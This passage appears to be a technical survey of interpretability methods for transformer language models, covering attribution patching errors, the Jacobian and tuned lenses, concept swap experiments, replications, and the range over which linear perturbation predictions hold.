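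Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* and estimated how much computation it saves. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching reduces the computation about 30,000-fold, to the equivalent of about four runs.

The estimates for the heads in a layer add up to the estimate for the whole attention layer, but this doesn't hold across layers, because an earlier head's estimate already includes the paths through later heads. To separate these paths, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the method to individual connections between components. It multiplies the change in the signal from one component to another by the gradient with respect to that signal, and averages the result over many prompt pairs.

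Nanda compared the estimates with real patching in GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The estimates were good for heads and for most whole layers, but bad for the first MLP layer and for the entire residual stream. The last result is unsurprising given the remainder bound, because replacing the entire stream is a large perturbation. But the method can also fail for ordinary layers, as Jafari and colleagues found for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

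*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of the estimates was between 7% and 69% of the range of the true effects. It was 15% to 22% for sentences with two names that the second prompt swaps, and 42% to 69% for factual prompts with one token replaced at random.

Most of the error comes from later layers. For MLP neurons, the score's curvature was 2 to 66 times that expected from the neuron's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. A correction that used only the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse.

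A better correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor series,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\mathsf T} H\, \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score through all later layers. It takes only one more backward pass, because the computer can find $H\delta$ without constructing $H$. On the name task in GPT-2, it reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%.

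The correction is unreliable for large patches. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single second-order correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, even five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. With enough steps the estimate should approach the true effect, so either the score changes very abruptly along the way or something else causes the gap between the estimates and the measurements.

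Zhang and colleagues found that the errors are partly systematic. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign, and each component's error tends to be similar across prompts of the same task. They therefore actually patch a small sample of components and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. They also correct the estimate of a component's average effect over many prompts using errors measured on a few earlier prompts, which removed 75% to 79% of the error on a factual task.

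### How the Jacobian changes with depth

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last-token streams of 1,000 text samples. To measure how much each block adds to the identity, they divided the size of $B_k$ by that of $J_k$, taking size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In Llama, this ratio falls from 0.963 in early blocks to 0.518 in late ones.

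If $I$ and $B_k$ do not overlap, the squared size of $J_k$ is the sum of their squared sizes. The identity's share of the total then rises from about 7% to 73%. For a perturbation in a random direction, an early block's response would be much larger than the perturbation itself, while in a late block the perturbation would make up most of the result. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the direct path works best close to the output.

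But Fernando and Guitchounts ran each block in isolation on a single token. A head then has only one position to attend to, so its attention weight is always 1 and a perturbation cannot change it. In a real prompt, heads divide their attention among many tokens, and the weights depend on the residual stream. The MLP layer's input also differs in the single-token setup, because attention brings in nothing from other positions. The measurements therefore leave out much of what attention does with a perturbation.

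They also multiplied the Jacobians to find how many directions pass through the whole stack. Any matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by factors called singular values, $\sigma_i$. The effective rank counts how many of these factors are large:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while singular values of 3 and 1 give about 1.4. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. It was 5.9 for all 42 blocks of Gemma together. In OLMo, the full stack had an effective rank of about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, so the architecture alone does not explain the low rank.

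The value of 436 is probably too low, because the calculation for Llama kept only the 512 largest singular values. Fernando and Guitchounts also don't specify whether the 6.7 comes from the Jacobians of single samples or from each block's mean over the samples. In a later experiment, they multiplied the means and obtained 7.1. A product of means can differ from the mean of the products. Suppose two blocks both multiply a perturbation by 2 on the same half of all texts and by 0 on the other half. Each block's mean factor is 1, so the product of the means is also 1. But the combined factor is 4 on the first half and 0 on the other, so its mean is 2.

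Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 directions "survive end-to-end". But the effective rank can also be low because a few directions grow while the others stay the same. If seven directions grew by a factor of 100 and the other 4,089 did not change, the effective rank would be about 12. A random perturbation would end up mostly in those seven directions, but one at right angles to them would reach the end intact.

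They attribute the low rank to non-normality, which lets a matrix stretch some vectors by more than the magnitude of any of its eigenvalues. Block 1 in the example is non-normal: both eigenvalues of $J_1$ are 1, yet it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), because the neuron reads one direction and writes to another. When they removed non-normality from every mean Jacobian in Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the full stack rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

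A path through two blocks contributes only if the second block reads what the first one writes. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 strongest output directions of each block with the 64 strongest input directions of the next. In Llama, the overlap was no greater than between random directions, with or without the identity term. In *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) instead report that the strongest directions of $B_k$, measured on whole prompts, align across depth in 38 trained models.

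The two results can both be true. Aubry and colleagues tested whether different blocks share input directions and whether they share output directions, while Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether one block's outputs match the next block's inputs. If every block read only the first entry of the stream and wrote only to the second, all blocks would have the same input direction and the same output direction, but no block's output would match the next block's input, so all paths through two or more blocks would contribute nothing.

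*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) avoids the problem of isolated blocks by computing exact Jacobians on 96 real prompts in four models. Each Jacobian runs from the middle block at one token to the last block at the next token, so every path passes through attention at least once. The study fits power laws to the 100 largest singular values. Under a power law, the values decline gradually, with no clear boundary between directions that pass through and directions that do not.

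### How similar the Jacobian is on different inputs

A Jacobian computed on one prompt is useful for another only if it changes little between the two prompts. Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each block of Gemma-2-2B on different inputs and compared them in pairs. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the strongest output directions of two Jacobians overlap, weighted by the singular values. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late blocks but was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, such as clouds, it was about 0.5 in the middle blocks.

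Experimenters often add steering vectors in the middle blocks, so the lower similarity there matters in practice. The score also ignores the input directions. For example, one matrix might turn $(a, b)$ into $(a, 0)$ and another might turn it into $(b, 0)$. Both write only to the first entry and have the same singular values, so they get the maximum score of 1. But if we add $v = (1, 0)$, the first matrix leaves it unchanged and the second maps it to zero. So even where the score is 0.8, the Jacobian from one prompt may poorly predict the effect of the same $v$ on another prompt.

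## One linear map averaged over many prompts

The Jacobian varies between prompts, so the first-order approximation needs new derivatives for each one. Using a single matrix $M_l$ per layer, which predicts a change of $M_l v$ in the final stream on every prompt, would take much less computation.

One main way to get such a matrix is to train it to reproduce the model's output from a middle layer's stream, as in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023). The other is to average the Jacobian over many prompts, 1,000 in the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026).

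The two methods can disagree even in a simple model. Suppose the final value at some position is $y = h + c$, where $h$ is the stream at that position and $c$ is what attention adds from an earlier position. If both positions carry the same information in all ordinary text, then $c = h$ and $y = 2h$, so a map trained to predict $y$ from $h$ has a slope of 2. But the derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1. If an experimenter adds 1 to $h$, $c$ stays the same and $y$ rises by 1, as the derivative predicts. The trained map would predict a rise of 2, even though it is accurate on ordinary text.

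### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why the logit lens fails in early layers. The later layers' additions are not zero on average, and the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned constant $b_l$ and a learned matrix $A_l$:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

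Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity and keeps the model's own weights fixed. Over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, it adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of the lens. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens responds to perturbations as the model does. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions that most affect the lens's output and replaced the stream's component along each direction with its average. The effects of these replacements on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

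In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the stream's component in the ten most influential directions with its value from another text. They then measured the cosine similarity between the change in log-probabilities that the lens predicted and the change in the model's output. The similarity was higher at layers closer to the output, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This comes close to testing how well the map predicts the effects of perturbations, but the cosine ignores the size of the change, and the test covers only directions that matter to the lens.

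Gurnee and colleagues found that the matrix of a tuned lens was close to the identity in the first third of the network. There, its advantage over the logit lens came only from its constant term, which is the same for every input. This constant cancels when the lens's outputs with and without a perturbation are subtracted, except for its influence on the normalisation. At those depths, the tuned lens therefore predicts almost the same effect for an added vector as the direct path does.

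### Maps for single relations

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged Jacobians for a narrower purpose. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they wanted a map from the model's representation of "Miles Davis" to the state from which it predicts "trumpet". If $F$ is the model's own computation and $J_i$ is its Jacobian at the example subject $s_i$, the map has the form

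$$F(s) \approx W s + b, \qquad W = \mathrm{mean}(J_i), \qquad b = \mathrm{mean}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

If $F(s) = s + s^2/10$ and the examples are $s = 1$ and $s = 3$, the slopes are 1.2 and 1.6. $W$ is their mean, 1.4, and $b$ is the mean of −0.1 and −0.9, or −0.5. For $s = 2$ the map gives 2.3, close to the true value of 2.4. Without the constant it would give 2.8.

In the language model GPT-J, these maps predicted the model's answers well for most relations. Simpler versions of the map did poorly, so both the matrix and the constant seem to be necessary. But for the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched GPT-J's answers in more than 6% of cases, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model uses some nonlinear computation for such relations. Since one matrix can fail to cover even a single relation, we should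 not expect a matrix averaged over all kinds of text to reproduce the later layers in detail.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens uses one averaged Jacobian per layer:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one, where the change has its effect. The prompts are 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's pretraining data. Gurnee and colleagues compute the matrices as follows:

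1. Run the model on a prompt and store the stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one entry of the target stream, set its derivative to 1 at every position, and run a backward pass. For each source position, this gives the sum of the effects on that entry at the same position and all later ones.
3. Average over the source positions to get one row of the matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat this for every entry of the target stream, and average the finished matrices over the prompts.

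For a stream with 4,096 entries, 1,000 prompts require about four million backward passes, though each pass covers all layers at once.

The second step adds up the effects on later positions, while the formula calls for an average. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions. The procedure divides the sum over all pairs by 128, so its result is 64.5 times as large as the average over pairs. This does not matter for the lens's readout, because normalisation removes the overall scale:

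$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

Anyone using $J_l v$ to predict the size of a perturbation's effect has to fix the scale first. A good readout is not evidence that the scale is right.

The readout is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. When $J_l = I$, this readout is the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call this direction a J-lens vector.

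For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default target is the stream just before the last block, because including that block sometimes added noise to the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the last block mainly calibrates the next-token prediction. The default matrix therefore approximates all the later blocks except the last, which the readout treats as adding nothing to the stream.

Another version froze the attention patterns, which blocks derivatives through queries and keys. This could increase the effect of ablating the lens's directions. Other versions kept only the effects at the source position, or only those at later positions, or took the median over prompts instead of the mean. The results were similar overall, although averaging with the default target was slightly better at revealing intermediate concepts.

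The lens needs much less data than the default amount. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on ten prompts outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports fitting a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with four prompts. This took about an hour on eight H200 chips, and the lens seemed to do reasonably well.

### A derivative applied to a whole activation

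A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the readout multiplies $J_l$ by the whole activation. The readout also omits the constant that the tuned lens and the relation maps include. In the example with $s + s^2/10$, omitting the constant changes the result from 2.3 to 2.8.

The missing constant does not matter for perturbations. Because an expectation is linear, $J_l v$ is exactly the average of the first-order effects of a small perturbation $v$ over all the prompts and positions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this to show that a token's J-lens vector is the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average, to first order. On a single prompt with Jacobian $J$, the prediction is off by $(J - J_l)v$, which can be large even though the average is exact.

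Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a justification for applying the matrix to whole activations. They treat the later layers as a function $f$ of the activation $h$. If $h$ has a Gaussian distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit to $f$, so using the average derivative as the slope, with the right constant added, would also give the best linear predictor of the output.

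For other distributions, the two slopes can differ. With $f(h) = h + h^2/10$, both slopes are 1.4 if $h$ is 0, 2 or 4 equally often. If $h$ is 0, 1 or 5 equally often, the average derivative is still 1.4, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.53. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects to the Gaussian argument because massive activations and other outliers make real activations far from Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues find that the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations are both largest in early layers, and they suggest that this is why the lens fails there.

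The argument also requires that the output depend on the stream at only one position. In the model $y = h + c$, the best-fitting slope would still be 2 and the derivative 1 even if $h$ were Gaussian. Attention layers make the output depend on other positions too, so the average Jacobian need not be the best linear predictor even when the activations are Gaussian.

### Effects that cancel in the average

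Suppose a vector raises a token's score by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is 0, so the averaged matrix predicts no change, even though the vector changes the score on every prompt.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* measures this with "context coherence", the length of the average response to a direction divided by the average length of the responses. It is 0 in this example, 0.5 if the effect is +1 on three quarters of the prompts and −1 on the others, and 1 if the effect is always the same. Effects can also cancel across positions. If a vector changes a score by +1, −1, +1 and −1 at the next four tokens, the sum is 0. The length of the averaged response to a direction $u$ is therefore a product of three factors:

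$$\lVert J_l u \rVert = \rho_c(u)\,\rho_\tau(u)\,a(u)$$

where $\rho_c$ is the context coherence, $\rho_\tau$ is the corresponding coherence across positions, and $a$ is the average size of the response. A direction with a large response can vanish from the lens because either coherence is low.

The average can also have properties that none of the individual Jacobians has. If one prompt's Jacobian rotates a vector by 60 degrees and another's rotates it by −60 degrees, both preserve its length, but their average halves it. In the study's measurements on four open language models, the singular values of the mean Jacobian differed visibly from those of Jacobians on individual prompts.

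It tested the theory on a two-layer transformer trained to track several hidden states. For some of these states, a "key" in the previous token determined whether the next observation had its usual meaning or the opposite one. The lens's strongest directions matched the hidden states in the order the theory predicted. But when both meanings were equally common, the transformer's context coherence was well above the theoretical value of 0. The model may have converted the observations into a common form before using them, which would reduce cancellation. It is not yet known whether large models do this to the same degree.

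Several methods are designed to reduce the information lost in averaging. The same study multiplies effects at different distances by an oscillating weight, so that effects of +1, −1, +1, −1 can add up instead of cancelling. This recovered the expected states in the toy model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the eight with signed weights. If the clusters separated the two groups of prompts in the first example, the groups would have slopes of +1 and −1 instead of a shared slope of 0.

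Yan and colleagues keep only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians. In Qwen3-8B, they counted how many combinations of layer and position had a known intermediate concept among the lens's top ten tokens. Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, while keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. This filter removes weak effects that add noise, but strong effects with opposite signs still cancel in the average.

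### Recovering concepts the model does not output

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on prompts that require the model to work out a concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the next token. The six sets of prompts covered two-step facts, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. They checked how highly each lens ranked the concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and associations and larger for the other four.

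The tuned lens performed worst, recovering almost no concepts for associations and rhymes. On a prompt that required the model to go from Mars to its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. Training a map to predict the output favours skipping the intermediate step, because the step and the answer occur together in ordinary text.

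*J-Space* (2026) gives a similar example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appears in the Jacobian lens at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22–24, before the readout changes to "legs" and "claws". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise, and its vectors occupy only a small part of the residual stream's dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the average Jacobian fails to read them. Cancellation in the average and the long distance to the output could both cause such a failure.

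The Jacobian lens is also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Through most of the network, its probabilities differ from the model's even more than the logit lens's do. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the computation before the answer. But it makes $J_l$ a poor substitute for the later layers when applied to the whole activation, even though $J_l$ includes average effects of those layers that the logit lens ignores.

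### Ablations and swaps

A readout can show a concept without using the direction that the model uses, so Gurnee and colleagues also ablated each lens's direction for the intermediate concept in two-step facts from the residual stream. Measured by KL divergence, ablating the J-lens direction changed the output probabilities about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

They also swapped concepts. If the stream has the coordinates 3 and 0.5 along two perpendicular J-lens vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1, the swap makes them 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the stream alone. This is the perturbation $-2.5\,v_1 + 2.5\,v_2$. (Real J-lens vectors are not perpendicular, so the coordinates come from a least-squares calculation.)

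In one experiment, the prompt told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-lens vector of the chosen item with that of another brought the new item into the top five outputs in 88% of trials. Another experiment tested whether other representations of a concept work as well. It used the stream recorded just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept, minus the average for other concepts. This difference vector was split into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, called its J-space component, and a remainder. With all perturbations scaled to the same size, swaps along the J-space component succeeded in 59% of trials and swaps along the remainder in 5%, although the remainder held about 93% of the vector's variance.

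These directions clearly affect the model's output. But the experiment favours J-lens vectors, because they are constructed to raise a word's score on average, and that word is the output being measured.

Two-step questions are a harder test. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, swaps led to the expected answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on Haiku 4.5. Swaps between intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps between answers, which is evidence against the possibility that the vectors already contained the answers.

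The averaged matrix gives a useful direction to perturb, but it does not capture how the perturbation changes the answer. The vector for "ant" is the direction that most efficiently raises the score of "ant", averaged over all kinds of text. The answer changes to 6 because the model's later, nonlinear layers retrieve the number of legs an ant has, which they do only when the prompt requires it.

The same swap can also have different effects on different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when the task was to continue the passage. They found this pattern across eight passages. A fixed matrix predicts the same shift for the same vector whatever the task, so it cannot predict both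 results correctly.

### Replications and later tests

The clearest negative result comes from an independent replication on GPT-2, which measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium it did better at only 1 of 23 layers, by one rank. In checks of the code, setting $J_l = I$ reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the real network.

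Too little data is an unlikely explanation, since increasing the replication from 30 to 150 sequences barely changed the result. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the lens's average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens was still far better. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst at next-token prediction in Claude. Belrose and colleagues had noted that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, so it was a hard baseline to beat.

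The replication's other test, which is more damaging, measured the probability that each lens gave to the actual tokens up to five positions ahead. The average in $J_l$ includes effects on later positions, so the Jacobian lens should have had an advantage. But at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, its log-probabilities were 8 to 9 nats lower than those of the logit lens, making its probabilities thousands of times smaller. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, most of the lens's advantage in Claude comes from including later positions, which makes this failure harder to dismiss.

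Still, the replication did not test swaps or the concepts a model uses without saying them, which are not the same as the later words of a text. Its largest model has 355 million parameters. The replication shows that the lens does not help with every model and measure, but it doesn't contradict the results on intermediate concepts in larger models.

The review describes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. It considers the core claims confirmed, though the individual results are mixed:

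| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Translation | Replicated for readouts and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked highly |
| Naming a chosen item | Weak positive effect of swaps |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step facts is ambiguous because the test used pairs such as France and Paris. If the directions for the two are related, swapping France for another country also changes part of the representation of the answer. The review suggests that experimental error or the weaker model could explain the failures on rhymes and arithmetic.

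*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the original procedure to transformers that run the same blocks several times. In both looped models, matrices that mapped to the final state gave unusable readouts, but matrices that mapped to a nearer state gave usable ones. Swaps along the directions of these nearer-state matrices also changed the answers as expected. An averaged linear map can therefore be useful over part of a network even when it fails over the whole.

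The size of the perturbation also matters. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers found it easy to make swaps too strong on the smaller models, and they had to apply them at fewer layers to get the intended answer.

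## How large a change can be before the linear prediction fails

The first-order approximation is exact only in the limit as the perturbation shrinks to zero, but ablating a head, patching the stream or adding a steering vector makes a change of finite size. The remainder bound gives no practical limit on that size for a real model, so researchers have measured the usable range directly. The range depends on the perturbation's direction and on its length relative to the residual stream vector.

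### Size relative to the stream

Because of normalisation, the length of $v$ affects later layers only relative to the length of $h$. If $v$ is at right angles to $h$, adding it turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is $\lVert v \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$. A vector of length 10 turns a stream of length 100 by about 6 degrees and a stream of length 10 by 45 degrees. The stream grows with depth, so the same steering vector can be a large perturbation in an early block and a small one in a late block.

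A vector that points along the stream changes its length without turning it. To separate the two effects, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the stream towards a direction $d$ and keep its length constant:

$$h(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,h + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp \rVert}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $h$. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, rotating $h$ by 30 degrees toward $d$ gives roughly (4.60, 1.96), which still has length 5.

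The size of a change can also be compared with the typical distance between two real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured an average distance of about 82 between residual streams on different tokens halfway through GPT-2 Small. Replacing the whole stream with one from an unrelated text is therefore a perturbation of about that length.

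### Direction

Two perturbations of the same length can have very different effects on the output. The simplest baseline is an isotropic random vector, which is equally likely to point in any direction. It spreads its length over every dimension of the stream, while real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim found that such vectors change GPT-2 Small's output less than differences between two artificial activations drawn with the mean and covariance of real ones do.

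A direction can seem to have an unusually large effect on the output because the baseline it is compared with has a weak one. The error in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation changes the output far more than an isotropic random vector of the same length, which researchers had called pathological. When differences between activations were used as the baseline instead, the error's effect was generally much closer to the baseline's, though this varied by layer.

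Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that moving a stream towards another real activation changes the output sooner than moving it towards a random one. But the direction from the original activation $h$ to a target is the target minus $h$, so moving along it also removes part of $h$. When Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and random ones had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in the original finding.

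The output is much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed by up to about 70-fold between the least and most sensitive directions they tested. The error measured for random vectors is therefore a poor estimate of the error for a steering vector of the same length.

### Where the response is close to linear

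Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, multiplied the input vector of one token by $1 - \varepsilon$ and measured the length of the resulting change in the residual stream at later positions. In Gemma-2-2B, this length was proportional to $\varepsilon$ at every depth for $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B, it was proportional at the last layer for somewhat smaller values of $\varepsilon$.

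The texts were sequences of random tokens. The perturbation was unusually mild because it pointed along the token's own vector, and normalisation largely removes such a change from the first layer's input. A 10% change in a different direction could have a larger effect.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added random vectors of length $r$ to the embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The resulting change grew in the first few blocks, stayed roughly constant in length through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last blocks. In the middle, its length was proportional to $r^{0.993 \pm 0.007}$, so doubling $r$ multiplied it by about 1.99. A linear response would have an exponent of 1, and one dominated by second-order terms would have an exponent of 2. The smallest vectors did not follow this power law, but only because of rounding in 16-bit arithmetic.

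This is good evidence of a linear range, but it does not show that the range includes perturbations as large as a patch or a steering vector. The exponent also describes only the length of the change in the stream, not its direction or its effect on the logits.

Jaca and colleagues also measured which parts of a block stretch small changes. Both attention and the MLP layer stretch a change in their most sensitive direction at every depth. The MLP layer also stretches changes in random directions on average, except in the first few blocks. Normalisation counteracts this by shrinking the change before it reaches the layer. If normalisation divides a change by 10 and the MLP layer then multiplies it by 3, the layer adds a change only 0.3 times the size of the one the skip connection carries.

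Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested a linear model of how injected directions evolve. They add a vector to the last token's stream before block $k$, with strength $u_k$, and describe the resulting change by only 32 coordinates $r_k$:

$$r_{k+1} \approx \bar{A}_k\, r_k + \bar{B}_k\, u_k$$

The matrices come from the Jacobian of each block on a given prompt. The first coordinate follows the injected direction, which is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as toxic and harmless comments. The other coordinates follow the directions into which the blocks turn it. Multiplying the matrices predicts the gain of each layer, which is how much a unit injection at that layer changes the final residual stream along the same concept's direction.

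They compared these predictions with gains measured in the full model on ten classification tasks. The average rank correlation across layers was about 0.77 in GPT-2 Small, 0.81 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large. The linear model also gave a good way to spread an injection over several layers. Injecting equally at all layers often took two to five times as much energy (the sum of the squared strengths) as this method for the same effect.

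The agreement is impressive for such a small model, but the injected vectors had lengths of only 0.01 to 0.5, while activations in the middle of GPT-2 Small are about 82 apart. Second-order errors also cancel in the measurement, because it adds and subtracts the same vector and takes half the difference between the outputs. For the layer that computes $h^2/10$, the derivative at $h = 2$ is 0.4, so the linear prediction is that adding 3 changes the output by 1.2 and subtracting 3 changes it by −1.2. The actual changes are 2.1 and −0.3, but half the difference between them is 1.2, which matches the linear prediction exactly.

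Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested larger effects in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They added random noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, rather than to its activations, and checked how often a first-order approximation of the logits reproduced the resulting changes in the model's top token on an arithmetic task.

| Noise scale | Changed top tokens reproduced |
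|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 (used in their other experiments) | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

So a linear prediction can remain useful for changes large enough to alter the output, then lose most of its accuracy by the time the changes are six times larger. But at the smallest scales, the top token changes mainly where two tokens were almost tied, and such changes should be easy to predict. The percentages also leave out predicted changes that did not happen. The noise is added at every layer in random directions, so the thresholds may differ for a vector added at one layer.

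### Plateaus and sharp changes

In other experiments, the output hardly changed at first and then changed suddenly. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated early activations of GPT-2 Small towards random targets. When they started from a real activation, the KL divergence between the original and the new output stayed near zero until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas it rose immediately when they started from an artificial activation with realistic mean and covariance. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

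In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's stream after the first layer with $A + \alpha(B - A)$, where $A$ and $B$ are real activations. They did this for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and measured how far the final stream moved. A linear response would make this distance proportional to $\alpha$.

For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve in Qwen2-0.5B was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. For two prompts that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", it was almost straight. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results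 in several other model families but not in Gemma.

The residual stream appears to be divided into stable regions within which the output varies little. A single region can cover many settings of the neurons. A path between two unrelated prompts typically crossed only one region boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, found that the jump in GPT-2 Large became sharper with every layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding the attention outputs fixed along the path had little effect on the jump, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus entirely. The derivatives of the MLP layers were also much larger at the boundary than on either side, so a derivative taken at the starting point does not predict the jump.

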